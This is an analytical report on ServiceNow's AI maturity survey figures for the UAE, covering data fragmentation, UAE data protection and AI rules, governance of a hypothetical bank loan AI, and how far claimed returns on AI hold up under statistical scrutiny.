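The UAE is low on both measures, which fits ServiceNow's explanation. Saudi Arabia has replaced slightly fewer old systems but has more autonomous workflows, and Singapore is far ahead on replacement but not on autonomy. The correlation between the two measures is a weak 0.29 across the five countries other than the UK, and 0.16 with the UK included. Excluding both the UK and the UAE, it is −0.20, so the positive result for the five countries depends entirely on the UAE's seven executives with autonomous workflows.

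Five countries are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.93. The shares with autonomous workflows have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points across the six countries, and random sampling alone would produce about 2.2. There may be no real differences between the countries for legacy systems to explain, so the comparison neither supports nor refutes ServiceNow's claim.

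Using the data barrier instead gives a slightly better result for ServiceNow. The UK's figure was 73%. Singapore's release gave no figure, so Australia replaces it in the set of six countries. The correlation with autonomous workflows is −0.39, so countries with more data complaints tend to have fewer such workflows, but with only six countries this is still far too weak to rule out chance. Complaints are also a poor measure of data quality, because an organisation that has only used chatbots may not have discovered its data problems yet.

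ServiceNow found that 25% of organisations in Singapore had integrated AI workflows across business functions, compared with 16% worldwide, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. This fits the idea that connected systems help organisations use AI across departments. But AI-enabled workflows was also the only one of the seven pillars on which Singapore scored below the global average. Replacing old systems seems to make some integration easier without guaranteeing that daily work changes.

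Comparing organisations is better than comparing countries. Struble reported that 64% of Pacesetters use digital technologies to integrate and optimise their data, compared with 14% of other organisations. As with autonomous workflows, part of this gap comes from how the score is built, because data modernisation is one of its pillars.

Among the Pacesetters, 64% had integrated their data but only 36% had autonomous workflows, so at least 28% had integrated data without autonomous workflows. Connected data alone is therefore not enough. To show whether it helps, ServiceNow could publish the share with autonomous workflows among organisations with and without integrated data, ideally comparing firms of similar size and industry. Even then, integration might not explain the difference, since rich, well-run companies may be better at both, and some companies replace old systems because they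 have already decided to use AI.

ServiceNow's own customers report similar problems. NTT DATA's *ServiceNow Insights and Vision Report 2026/27* surveyed more than 350 of them, and 59% said their AI was stuck in small pilots or confined to specific functions. These organisations already had software meant to connect departments, though some may use it only for IT support. In its infographic, NTT DATA (2026) reported that roughly three in ten expected difficulty scaling AI in their current environment, and a similar share thought it would take a major redesign. These figures would probably be higher if fragmented systems were the main obstacle for nearly everyone. NTT DATA still blames fragmentation, but it has a commercial interest in that explanation because it sells ServiceNow services.

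IDC's benchmark, which is less closely tied to ServiceNow, found weak controls and unprepared staff alongside poor data. This supports the view that data is one of several obstacles rather than the main one.

*Mapping AI into Production*, an April 2026 study from INSEAD and Harvard that ServiceNow quotes in an article on future trends, offers a rival explanation. It describes the central obstacle as a "mapping problem", meaning that companies struggle to find where AI would be useful and how those uses fit together. A hotel with perfectly connected systems would still have this problem if nobody had noticed that new employees wait three days for a laptop. The two explanations call for different spending, because connecting systems requires engineers, while finding uses for AI requires people who know the hotel's work.

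Disconnected data slows the use of AI because an agent can't act on a record it can't find or rely on. It is unknown how much of the UAE's low share of autonomous workflows this explains, and replacing old systems is only one way to reduce the problem.

### Where UAE organisations may keep and send data

Organisations sometimes keep data apart because the law requires it. Chambers' *TMT 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose UAE chapter comes from the law firm Al Tamimi, describes a federal law on personal data, stricter rules for some industries, and separate regimes in two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM). In outline:

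| Data | Main rule on location and transfer |
|---|---|
| Personal data on the mainland | May go abroad with adequate protection there or appropriate safeguards |
| Health data | Generally stays in the UAE unless a health authority approves |
| Bank and insurance data | Major or offshore outsourcing needs the central bank's non-objection and a "master system of record" in the UAE |
| Government data | Typically stays in the UAE unless authorised |
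| Personal data in DIFC and ADGM | Each zone has its own law, similar to Europe's |

The lawyer Charlotte Wright explains that the federal law does not apply to government data, data covered by the DIFC or ADGM laws, or health and banking data that have their own legislation. A company therefore has to work out which rules cover a record before deciding where an agent may process it.

The official English text of UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* defines cross-border processing broadly, to include displaying, retrieving or using personal data outside the country. If the hotel's agent runs on a computer in Ireland and looks up the accountant's salary, that would seem to count as a transfer, even if the computer stores nothing afterwards.

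It is harder to say whether the hotel may do this. The UAE law firm Hadef & Partners explains that the destination must ensure "an adequate level of data protection", but Chambers found no published list of countries that qualify. The US government's International Trade Administration had expected the detailed regulations in 2024, but in June 2026, Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reported that the UAE government had still not issued them and that nobody was clearly in charge of enforcing the law on private companies.

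A cautious company may respond by keeping more data separate than the law requires. ServiceNow's UAE results include no figure for legal obstacles, but in its India results, 55% of organisations named regulatory and compliance complexity as a concern, and 74% named data. Legal limits may be part of what UAE executives mean by poor "access", but probably not most of it.

The rules for hospitals are clearer and stricter. A hospital in Abu Dhabi can't simply send patient records to an AI model abroad, but it can use a model that runs in a UAE data centre if it meets the emirate's own security standard. The hospital must also keep health data for at least 25 years, according to Chambers. That makes a legacy system harder to replace, because the hospital has to move decades of records or keep them readable another way before it switches off an old patient database.

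These rules limit how far a company can follow the advice to put everything on one platform. Chambers recommends that organisations segment their data to meet the rules on location and regulators' access. Segmented data can still be connected. For example, a bank can keep its master records in the UAE and let an agent there answer a narrow question from another office, such as whether a customer has passed an identity check, without sending the whole file. But a single worldwide database would be simpler to design and maintain.

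The free zones add another boundary. A financial group may have one company in DIFC and another on the mainland, with different laws for the same kind of customer record. Morgan Lewis notes that the DIFC and ADGM data protection commissioners work independently of the federal law and already issue decisions and sanctions. Companies in the zones therefore have stricter supervision but a better idea of what the rules mean.

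Both the federal and DIFC rules are changing. On 14 June 2026 the UAE announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which takes over the federal data office that had never become fully operational. Morgan Lewis expects the new authority to finish the missing regulations, though not necessarily soon. Dayanand reports in *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules* that DIFC opened a 30-day consultation the same month on changes to its own rules for AI and data protection.

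Jain (2026) reports in *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland* that in November a federal decree-law allowed firms in the financial free zones to serve mainland customers. More firms may now hold records from both the free zones and the mainland, and their AI agents will have to apply the right rules to each record.

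## How weak governance affects the use of AI

An AI agent with accurate, connected data can still make bad decisions, so an organisation needs a way to catch them. In ServiceNow's survey, 16% of UAE organisations had processes for AI testing, auditing and risk assessment. The other 84% may still have some governance, such as an AI policy or a manager in charge of it, because the published wording covers only those three activities. The wording also doesn't specify how much of an organisation's AI the processes must cover, so a firm that tests one system out of twenty could be among the 16%.

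### Governing an AI that screens loan applications

Suppose a bank in Abu Dhabi receives 2,000 applications for personal loans a month, and an AI recommends which ones to approve.

The bank first needs an inventory of all the AI it uses, listing each system's purpose, supplier and data. Staff will remember to include the loan AI, but they might miss a feature that a supplier quietly added to the fraud software. *AI in motion* (2026), a study by the IBM Institute for Business Value with the Dubai Future Foundation, surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries. Only 27% of organisations knew where they were using AI, and 18% kept a current inventory.

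Before the bank uses the loan AI, it does a risk assessment to identify what could go wrong and who would suffer. The AI might refuse people who could easily repay, or approve loans that ruin the borrower. The bank uses the assessment to decide how strict the other checks should be. A chatbot that gives branch opening hours needs far fewer checks.

The bank can test the AI by running it on old applications and comparing its recommendations with what happened. However, the bank knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, not whether those it turned away would have. The test is therefore much better at finding bad approvals than unfair refusals.

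The bank should also compare approval rates across groups of applicants. Suppose the AI approves 60% of 500 applicants of one nationality and 48% of 500 applicants of another. The margin of error on that 12-point gap is about six points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The bank would then check whether income and existing debts do. Deleting nationality from the data may not close the gap, because an applicant's employer or district can also indicate nationality.

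A named owner is responsible for an AI system and can stop it. For a bank's loan AI, that might be the head of consumer lending, who knows what a bad loan looks like. The 2025 figures from Kotu and colleagues imply that about 44% of organisations worldwide had made significant progress on designating a team for AI policies and risks. But a team that writes policies for the whole bank may not notice that the loan AI has started rejecting nurses' applications.

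Logging means recording, for each application, the data the AI used, its recommendation, the model version and any change staff made. If the supplier updates the model in April and a customer complains in June about a refusal in March, the bank can't reconstruct the decision without the March record.

In an audit, someone outside the lending team checks a sample of decisions and tests whether the other controls work. If a share q of decisions is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n decisions includes at least one faulty one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 2% faulty, that chance is 64% for a sample of 50 and 95% for a sample of 150, though the auditor still has to recognise the fault.

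Finally, the bank needs a plan for incidents. If an update makes the AI read some monthly salaries as yearly ones, it will reject applicants who earn enough. Someone has to switch it off that day, staff have to take over the applications, and the bank has to search its logs for applicants who were wrongly rejected. The bank can also check its inventory to see whether another product uses the same model.

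### Whether governance speeds up or slows down adoption

ServiceNow argues that weak governance slows organisations down because managers won't approve what they can't check. Struble writes that building governance before deployment gives leading organisations the confidence to move fast. In the IBM Institute for Business Value survey, seven in ten executives said inadequate governance was already limiting their ability to scale AI.

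Suppose it costs AED 200 for an employee to check one of the loan AI's decisions, and a bad loan costs AED 10,000 on average. As with the hotel's invoices, checking everything saves money only above a certain error rate, here 2%. A manager who doesn't know whether the AI's error rate is 1% or 5% will sensibly keep all the checks.

Suppose the bank tests 100 of the AI's approvals on old applications and finds one bad loan, a rate of 1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the manager still can't safely drop the checks. If the bank tests 1,000 approvals and finds ten bad loans, the rate is the same, but the interval is 0.5% to 1.8%, entirely below 2%. With the larger test, the manager can remove most of the checks and defend the decision later.

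Testing can also have the opposite result. If 40 of the 1,000 approvals are bad, the bank will keep the checks or abandon the AI. In that case, good governance rightly reduces the use of AI.

The opposing argument is that approval processes delay useful projects. Deloitte lists "governance complexity" alongside integration and infrastructure problems among the reasons companies keep launching pilots without scaling them. If the bank's staff propose three AI projects a month and its risk committee can review only two, 12 projects will be waiting after a year, and the next one will have to wait six months. Some employees will use a chatbot on their own in the meantime, which leaves the bank with less oversight than before.

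The bank could avoid the queue by sorting projects by risk. If two of the three proposals each month are low-risk enough to need only a short form, the committee has only one to review.

IBM's separate systems for data intake, regulatory review and model oversight were also starting to slow its own AI projects. After IBM combined them into one process, the time to clear a dataset fell by 58% for external data and 62% for internal data. IBM sells governance software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting this result. Still, the old reviews did cause delays, and IBM reduced those delays without giving up the reviews. Majid Sultan AlMheiri, chief AI officer at the Dubai Health Authority, told IBM's researchers that governance has to come at the beginning, because "if you add governance at the end, it becomes a bottleneck".

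### What the country figures show

ServiceNow's national results allow a rough test. *Compare the Cloud* reported the UK's share for agentic AI, but ServiceNow's release for Australia omits that figure.

| Country | Have testing, auditing and risk processes | Use agentic AI | Use agentic AI without these processes (minimum) | Have autonomous workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 28% | 51% | 23% | 10% |
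| Australia | 23% | – | – | 8% |
| India | 22% | 54% | 32% | 11% |
| UK | 20% | 63% | 43% | 6% |
| Saudi Arabia | 18% | 48% | 30% | 10% |
| Germany | 16% | 58% | 42% | 11% |
| UAE | 16% | 57% | 41% | 7% |
| Global | 20% | 59% | 39% | 9% |

Across Singapore, India, Saudi Arabia, Germany and the UAE, there is a mild tendency for countries with more governance to have fewer organisations with AI agents (a correlation of −0.47). Adding the UK weakens the correlation to −0.33. If governance helped AI spread, the correlation should tend to be positive.

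This comparison doesn't show that governance limits the use of agents. With only five countries, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.96 to 0.70, so the correlation could be strongly negative, strongly positive or zero. Agent use may not even differ between the countries, since the largest gap, ten points between Germany and Saudi Arabia, has a margin of error of about 12 points.

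One result from Singapore does fit the argument about delays. According to ServiceNow, 18% of organisations there had made no progress on advanced AI, compared with 11% worldwide, a gap too large to be due to chance. Some of the Singapore organisations may be waiting for approval, and others may be small firms that see no use for agents. The published results don't distinguish between the two.

The fourth column of the table is more informative because it doesn't depend on comparing countries. Only 16 UAE organisations have testing, auditing and risk processes, so at least 41 of the 57 that use agents (about 72%) lack them. Missing governance hasn't stopped most of these organisations from adopting agents.

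Kotu and colleagues found similar evidence in the 2025 edition. About 40% of executives were considering adding agentic AI within a year, and most felt they lacked the guardrails to do it properly. The use of agents still grew rapidly afterwards.

### Wide use and large-scale use

ServiceNow argues that using agents somewhere is different from trusting them with important work. In its German release, it calls governance a "Skalierungsfaktor", a factor that helps organisations scale AI. In its Indian release, it attributes the gap between the 54% with agents and the 11% with autonomous workflows partly to caution about where AI should act independently.

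The distinction makes sense. An employee who reads an agent's draft letter before sending it is checking the agent's work, so the bank can manage without a formal test. If the loan AI approves applications by itself, testing, logs and audits have to replace that check. In the 2025 edition, ServiceNow's Dorit Zilbershot described people moving from involvement in every step to supervising agents and stepping in when necessary. To do that, they need something to alert them to problems.

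As evidence, Struble reports that 69% of Pacesetters build trust and transparency into AI processes from the outset, compared with 16% of other organisations. Pacesetters are also far more likely to have autonomous workflows. However, governance is another of the pillars used to score them, so this comparison is partly circular too.

The country figures give little support to ServiceNow's argument. Across the seven countries in the table, the correlation between governance processes and autonomous workflows is only 0.14. Germany and the UAE have the same share of organisations with governance processes and almost the same share with agents, but 11% of German organisations have autonomous workflows, compared with 7% in the UAE. Governance processes, as the survey measures them, can't explain that difference, which is small enough to be due to chance.

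ServiceNow could test its reply with answers it already has. If autonomous workflows and governance processes were unrelated, only about one of the seven UAE organisations with autonomous workflows would be among the 16 with governance processes, so finding all seven there would be striking. Seven organisations are very few, but ServiceNow could run the same test on the roughly 400 organisations with autonomous workflows in its worldwide sample.

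Safety is even harder to judge, because the published figures cover what organisations have in place, not how often their AI makes mistakes. Readers could easily confuse the two. The Australian release has a heading stating that one in four AI outputs is verified, but the figure beneath it is the share of organisations with testing or auditing processes, which is 23%. These organisations might check all their outputs or only a small fraction.

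The IBM Institute for Business Value asked executives about damage from AI failures and estimated that a company with revenue of $20bn loses roughly $140m a year to them, or 0.7% of revenue. It attributed half of that to weak governance. But the executives estimated these losses themselves, and most of their organisations didn't know where they were using AI. A bank without logs may never learn that its loan AI turned away good customers, so the organisations with the weakest governance may report the smallest losses.

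### Surveys that put the UAE ahead

The UAE's results look much better in the IBM study than in ServiceNow's. Dubai Media Office's *DFF and IBM global study shows UAE ahead of peers* reports that around 20% of organisations in the country are implementing AI governance platforms, compared with 12% worldwide.

These platforms are software that coordinates an organisation's AI systems and applies its rules to them. Buying one doesn't ensure that a bank tests its loan AI for bias, and a bank can test thoroughly using only a spreadsheet. The UAE figure also covers organisations "currently implementing" a platform, while IBM's global report describes the 12% as having one in place. If the announcement's wording is accurate, the UAE figure may include unfinished projects that the global one leaves out.

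The UAE's lead could also be due to chance. The study gives no sample size for the country, but the Middle East and Africa together made up 10% of the respondents, or about 100 people. If 50 of them were in the UAE, the confidence interval for its 20% runs from 11% to 33%, which includes the global figure.

According to the same announcement, only 13% of UAE organisations apply comprehensive governance frameworks to all their AI initiatives. This is close to ServiceNow's 16%, so the two studies' findings are closer than their headlines suggest.

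IBM's case for platforms is weaker than it looks. The study reports that organisations with strong, coordinated governance are 13 times more likely to be scaling AI. It scores organisations on an index that combines governance measures with platform adoption, then compares the top quarter with the bottom quarter. But a company with hundreds of AI systems has more reason to buy a platform than one with three, so the top organisations may have scaled AI before they adopted a platform.

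Another claim, that full coordination has six times the productivity impact of compliance alone, seems to come from dividing the whole effect by compliance's share. IBM split the effect among five governance capabilities. Compliance accounts for 16%, and 100 ÷ 16 is about six. Coordination itself accounts for only 17%.

ServiceNow's 2025 index also made UAE governance look stronger than it did a year later. MEA Tech Watch reported that 45% of UAE organisations had made significant progress in AI data governance in the 2025 index, compared with 42% in 2024 and 16% in the year after. Irish Tech News' *AI maturity falls across EMEA despite rising investment* gives a 2025 figure of 42% for Europe and the Middle East together.

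A change in the survey questions explains most of the drop. In 2025, executives reported whether they had made "significant progress" on tasks such as addressing data governance and security and creating AI policies, so a bank with a half-drafted policy could say yes. The 2026 figure counted organisations that had implemented testing, auditing and risk processes, which is harder to claim. The UK figure also fell, from 47% with strong progress in 2025, according to IT Brief UK, to 20% with the processes in 2026, and the two countries are unlikely to have dismantled their governance at the same time.

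The UAE's 2025 figure was also typical, at about one percentage point below the global average. Globally, 63% of Pacesetters and 42% of other organisations reported significant progress on data governance, security and AI policies. Weighting the two groups by size gives an average of about 46%.

| What executives reported | UAE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Significant progress on AI data governance (2025) | 45% | 42% in Europe and the Middle East |
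| Strongly agree that they have good visibility of their AI (2025) | 39% | 37% globally |
| Implementing an AI governance platform (2026) | 20% | 12% globally |
| Have implemented testing, auditing and risk processes (2026) | 16% | 20% globally |
| Apply full governance frameworks to all AI initiatives (2026) | 13% | – |

The visibility figures are from ServiceNow's 2025 data sheet on Europe and the Middle East. The share of organisations that answer yes tends to shrink as the question gets more concrete. Many executives report progress, but far fewer report a finished process that covers everything.

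The choice of question can also change how a country compares with the global average within one survey. In 2026, Australia was above that average for testing and auditing, at 23% against 20%. But only 17% of its organisations had a system to manage and track governance and compliance, below the 26% that ServiceNow's global page gives for what seems to be the same question. The UAE is probably about average, but neither 2026 survey had enough respondents there to show more than that.

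### Which UAE rules bind organisations

The bank's duties depend partly on where it operates and who supervises it. In June 2026, Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* found no standalone federal law on AI. General laws still apply, including those on cybercrime, civil liability and personal data.

| Rule | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federal data protection law | Most organisations on the mainland | Binding, but without its detailed regulations as of June 2026 |
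| Central bank guidance on AI | Licensed financial institutions | Not binding, but supervisors expect institutions to follow it |
| DIFC regulation on autonomous systems | Organisations under DIFC's data protection law | Binding |
| National AI charter | Anyone who develops or uses AI | Voluntary principles |

The federal data protection law has been in force since January 2022. According to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), it gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. The bank's customers in the loan example may be unable to use this right, because the law excludes banking data that has its own legislation. Someone an AI rejected for a hotel job would probably have a better case.

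The word "solely" is also open to argument. If a hotel manager must approve each rejection, the decision is formally no longer fully automated, even if the manager approves 200 rejections in an hour and so checks very little.

For now, the right is also hard to enforce. Morgan Lewis notes that the missing regulations are supposed to settle how people's rights work in practice. Chambers and Partners' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) explains that enforcement cannot begin until six months after those regulations are issued. Even if the government issued them at the end of 2026, enforcement would not begin until mid-2027.

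Guidance from the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) matters more to the bank in Abu Dhabi, which needs the CBUAE's licence and so has good reason to follow its advice. The CBUAE (2026) announced the guidance on 23 February. Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* describes its principles as non-binding but says they set clear expectations for the sector. Hadef & Partners' *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE 2026* (2026) takes the same view.

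The guidance covers much of what the loan AI needs. The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* (2026) reports that institutions should have a documented governance framework. Plenitude's *CBUAE Issues New AI and ML Guidance for Financial Institutions* (2026) adds that boards and senior managers remain accountable for AI, and that institutions should test regularly for bias, including after major changes to a model. The compliance company Tsaaro also lists a live inventory and a risk assessment before deployment. It writes that the guidance "mandates" these steps, but the guidance is non-binding.

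It is not yet clear whether the CBUAE's guidelines will speed up or slow down banks' use of AI. Reddy (2026) reported in *Experts welcome CBUAE’s guidelines on use of AI by financial institutions* that experts expected the added clarity to help banks balance innovation with risk management and consumer protection. A bank that had postponed using AI for loans because it didn't know what supervisors wanted may now go ahead, while one that had planned to launch without testing for bias will need more time.

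A lender in DIFC has firmer duties because the zone's data protection rules have, since 2023, regulated autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that process personal data. Organisations must tell people when they use such a system, and must have an officer responsible for it if the use is high-risk. DIFC consulted on changes to its AI and data rules in June 2026, so lenders there should check for a newer version.

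The government's 2024 national charter sets out 12 principles, including human oversight and avoiding bias. It can guide a bank writing its own policy, but a customer can't rely on it to challenge a refusal.

The new federal authority for AI and data could eventually tighten some of these duties. Al Tamimi & Company point out that its importance depends on whether it gets powers to make rules, supervise organisations and enforce compliance. Morgan Lewis describes a mandate that includes compliance by federal bodies, so private companies may notice little change at first.

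A binding AI law might not raise the UAE's 16% quickly. German organisations report the same share, although they are subject to the EU's AI Act, which is taking effect in stages. Singapore, which has relied mainly on voluntary guidance for AI, has the highest share in the table.

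## Whether more mature organisations earn higher returns

ServiceNow argues that organisations that spend money on connecting data, testing AI and training staff earn back far more than they spend. Its Pacesetters, the top fifth of the index, had an average return on investment (ROI) of 160% on AI. According to MEA Tech Watch's report of the UAE announcement, they were also 5.6 times as productive as other organisations, 2.7 times as successful at scaling AI and 2.6 times as effective at managing risk.

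ROI is gain minus cost, divided by cost, so at 160% an organisation gets back $260 for every $100 it spends on AI. ServiceNow expects the figure to reach 194%, or $294 back, but has published two different dates. Its page for the global report gives the date as "next year", while Struble and Short, who both work for the company, put it two years away.

The earlier date would require very rapid progress. Organisations worldwide expect to raise AI spending by 81% next year. If Pacesetters did the same, their benefits from AI would have to grow by 105% in a year to bring ROI to 194% (1.81 × 294 ÷ 260 = 2.05).

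The regional figures also point to the later date:

| Pacesetters in | ROI now | Projected ROI | Projected ÷ current | Times "more productive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 160% | 194% | 1.21 | 5.6 |
| EMEA | 164% | 199% | 1.21 | 5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 149% | 181% | 1.21 | 6 |

In every row the projected ROI is about 1.21 times the current one, which equals two years of growth at 10% a year (1.1 × 1.1). ServiceNow may therefore have applied one growth rate everywhere instead of averaging executives' forecasts. The words "we project" on its global page fit this, but in its German release ServiceNow wrote that the organisations themselves expect the rise. If ServiceNow did use a fixed rate, the 194% rests on an assumption and adds no evidence beyond the 160%.

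ServiceNow's announcement gave no ROI for the UAE, and the closest figure is the 164% for EMEA. A UAE figure would be very imprecise. If 20 of the 100 UAE executives worked for Pacesetters, and ROI had a standard deviation of 150 percentage points, the margin of error on the Pacesetters' average ROI would be about 66 points either way.

### What the figures may measure

MEA Tech Watch pointed out that the announcement gave no method for the productivity, scaling and risk figures. ServiceNow's global page and releases don't explain the ROI figure either, including which costs and benefits executives counted and over what period.

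These choices can change the result completely. Short reports that Standard Chartered saves more than 6,700 hours of personnel work a year with its new onboarding system. If an hour is worth $40, that is $268,000. The bank's costs are not public, but here are three ways to calculate ROI with invented ones:

| What the bank counts | Benefit | Cost | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hours saved, software only | $268,000 | $103,000 | 160% |
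| All hours saved, software plus $100,000 for training and data work | $268,000 | $203,000 | 32% |
| Only the quarter of the hours that staff put to good use, software only | $67,000 | $103,000 | −35% |

Averaging can raise the figure too, as it can with spending growth. A $10,000 trial with a 1,000% ROI and a $1m project with a 20% ROI have an average ROI of 510%, but the return on the combined spending is about 30%.

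Many executives' organisations probably hadn't calculated their return on AI. In the 2025 edition, Kotu and colleagues found that only 29% of respondents strongly agreed that they had clear metrics for the return on their AI investments. More than half had deployed over 100 uses of AI, but only 19% said these efforts were producing meaningful business results. Pacesetters may well measure returns better than most, but ServiceNow hasn't published how many of them calculated the returns behind the 160% figure from their accounts and how many estimated them.

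The 2025 edition also measured the payoff differently. Kotu and colleagues estimated that if all of the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, reached Pacesetter maturity, their gross margins (revenue minus the direct cost of what they sell) would rise by $113bn, or about $56m per company. Nobody can convert the $56m into an ROI, and so check whether returns have improved since, without knowing what the companies would have to spend.

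The productivity figure is even harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means that Pacesetters produce 5.6 times as much per employee as other organisations, or $1.12m if the others produce $200,000. AI could hardly explain a difference that large. More likely, ServiceNow divided the share of Pacesetters reporting a big productivity gain by the share of other organisations reporting one. That ratio would be 5.6 whether the shares were 56% and 10% or 5.6% and 1%. ServiceNow uses this kind of ratio on its global page, where it describes Pacesetters as 6.5 times more likely to use AI to improve or create products, services and sources of revenue.

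The most important missing number is the ROI of the other 79% of organisations. If they averaged 20%, Pacesetters would be far ahead, but if they averaged 150%, maturity would make little difference. ServiceNow wrote in its German release that most companies had seen only limited economic benefit from AI so far. This suggests a low ROI but gives no figure to compare with 160%.

### Why the figures don't show that maturity pays

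Even a large gap in ROI would not prove that maturity causes returns. This is partly because value creation is one of the seven pillars of the maturity score, so higher returns may themselves raise an organisation's score.

Two hypothetical retailers in Dubai both score 58 on each of the six pillars other than value creation. One happens to launch its AI shopping assistant just before a rival closes, its sales jump, and it scores 80 for value creation. The other scores 40. With equal weights, the first retailer's maturity score is (6 × 58 + 80) ÷ 7 = 61, and the second's is (6 × 58 + 40) ÷ 7 = 55. Only the first passes 60 and becomes a Pacesetter. A survey of these two would show that Pacesetters earn higher returns, although both retailers have equally good leadership, data, staff and governance.

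The effect could be large in a big sample too. If the seven pillars were unrelated and equally spread, each would correlate with the overall score at 1/√7, or 0.38. The top 21% would then score about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than the rest on value creation, purely because ServiceNow had selected them by overall score. If that pillar measured only ROI, with a standard deviation of 150 points, Pacesetters would lead by about 99 points.

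Real pillars are related to each other, so this is only a rough guide. The value creation pillar might also mainly measure whether organisations track their returns, not how high those returns are, which would weaken the effect. However, ServiceNow defines Transformer, the highest of its four stages of maturity, partly by an ROI of more than 200%. ServiceNow could remove the problem by recalculating the score without value creation and comparing ROI again. Lichtenberg reported that it plans to give commercial results more weight in 2027, which would make the problem worse.

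Organisations can also have high maturity and high returns because they are large or well run. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) matched a survey of British executives to company accounts and found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. Size can affect returns directly. Say a fraud detector costs $1m and saves a bank $2 per customer. A bank with 1.3 million customers saves $2.6m, an ROI of 160%, while an equally mature bank with 300,000 customers saves $0.6m and loses 40% of its investment.

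Success can also lead to maturity rather than result from it. A company whose first AI project pays off has the money and a good reason to train its staff and start another.

Finally, executives estimated their own returns as well as their own maturity, and someone who approved a large AI budget has a reason to believe that it worked. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) covered research that found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity. Executives may still know their own results better than any outsider, but financial accounts would be much stronger evidence than their confidence.

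### How Pacesetters differ from the rest

ServiceNow has published more about what Pacesetters do than about what they earn:

| Practice | Pacesetters | Others | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attract, hire and keep AI talent | 68% | 10% | 58 | 7 |
| Provide ongoing AI training | 57% | 4% | 53 | 14 |
| Integrate their data | 64% | 14% | 50 | 5 |
| Communicate their AI vision across the organisation | 71% | 29% | 42 | 2 |
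| Have an AI vision that goes beyond efficiency | 57% | 21% | 36 | 3 |
| Have autonomous workflows | 36% | 2% | 34 | 18 |

The gap is largest for AI talent in percentage points, but largest for autonomous workflows as a ratio, because so few other organisations have any. Neither measure shows which practice would most benefit an organisation that adopted it.

These practices seem to count toward the maturity score, so some gap was inevitable, but the gap in training is still striking. Judging by the figures, about 15% of all organisations provide ongoing training, and roughly four in five of those are Pacesetters. Short adds that only 21% of organisations have assessed their employees' AI skills, and Lichtenberg reports that 59% have no long-term personnel plan for AI.

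Training could plausibly also raise returns. If 1,000 employees have an AI tool at $300 a year each and only 200 know how to use it well, the company pays $1,500 for each capable user. Training another 300 for $200 each would raise the total cost to $360,000 but lower the cost for each capable user to $720. Melinda McKinley, a chief operating officer at Standard Chartered, told ServiceNow that the bank began with its staff, studying their familiarity with AI and appetite for change long before it deployed any.

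A UAE organisation could hire and train people without replacing its software. ServiceNow's Diana David told Fortune's conference that the widest gaps were about people and that success was "not just technology".

### ServiceNow's commercial interest

ServiceNow's main advice is nevertheless about technology. On its global page, the company urges leaders to move their operations to a single AI platform that "serves as a control tower for business reinvention". ServiceNow uses almost the same words to describe itself in its Indian release, as "the AI control tower for business reinvention", and one of its products is called AI Control Tower.

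ServiceNow's earlier *How AI-ready organizations are keeping up and cashing in* similarly recommends a "platform approach". It reports that 66% of Pacesetters in the study used one, which means about a third became Pacesetters without one.

The company's examples of success are its own customers. Short's article announces the winners of an award open only to them, and credits much of the winners' progress to ServiceNow products. Takeda, a drug company, used the AI features in these products 1.66 million times in under a year, but that figure doesn't measure what the company gained. NEC, a Japanese technology company, cut its operational workload by 480,000 hours, but ServiceNow was one of several platforms it used. Readers can't judge how typical these results are because ServiceNow doesn't also describe customers whose projects failed.

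The survey's data could still be accurate. Companies often know a lot about the problems they sell solutions to, and ServiceNow has published results that are awkward for a seller of AI, including the drop in the average score in 2025. Organisations that don't sell ServiceNow products, such as IDC, name many of the same barriers.

The case for better data, training and governance is therefore much stronger than the case for a single platform. A company can connect its systems with software from several suppliers or write some of it itself. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report on the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools. Nearly half of the organisations with the highest returns from AI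 had done so.

### What other surveys found about returns

McKinsey's findings on returns are less favourable than the 160%. It surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, and only 37% said AI had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of AI-using organisations scaling AI across the business had grown from 38% to 44%.

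Yet 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Both results can be true. If an analyst finishes a report two hours early, the company's profit rises only if it uses those hours to sell more, improve its products or spend less on staff. Respondents also reported savings in particular functions, most often supply chains, customer service operations and manufacturing, but these can be too small to notice in the whole company's profit.

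Tinkoff and colleagues also looked at what successful organisations do. They avoided some of ServiceNow's circularity by first identifying respondents who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and described its value as significant, and then comparing their practices with everyone else's. Nearly three-quarters of these "high performers" had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

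This supports ServiceNow's view that redesigning work matters, but the survey included only 92 high performers, compared with 1,429 others. About 68 of the high performers had redesigned their workflows, as had about 357 of the others. So only 16% of the organisations that redesigned their workflows were high performers, compared with 2% of those that hadn't. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of redesign, and its respondents estimated their own results.

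Yotzov and colleagues ran a larger survey and had less commercial interest in the answer. With help from central banks, they questioned executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Staff recruited the American and British respondents by telephone to confirm their positions. These respondents were not paid, so impostors had little reason to take part.

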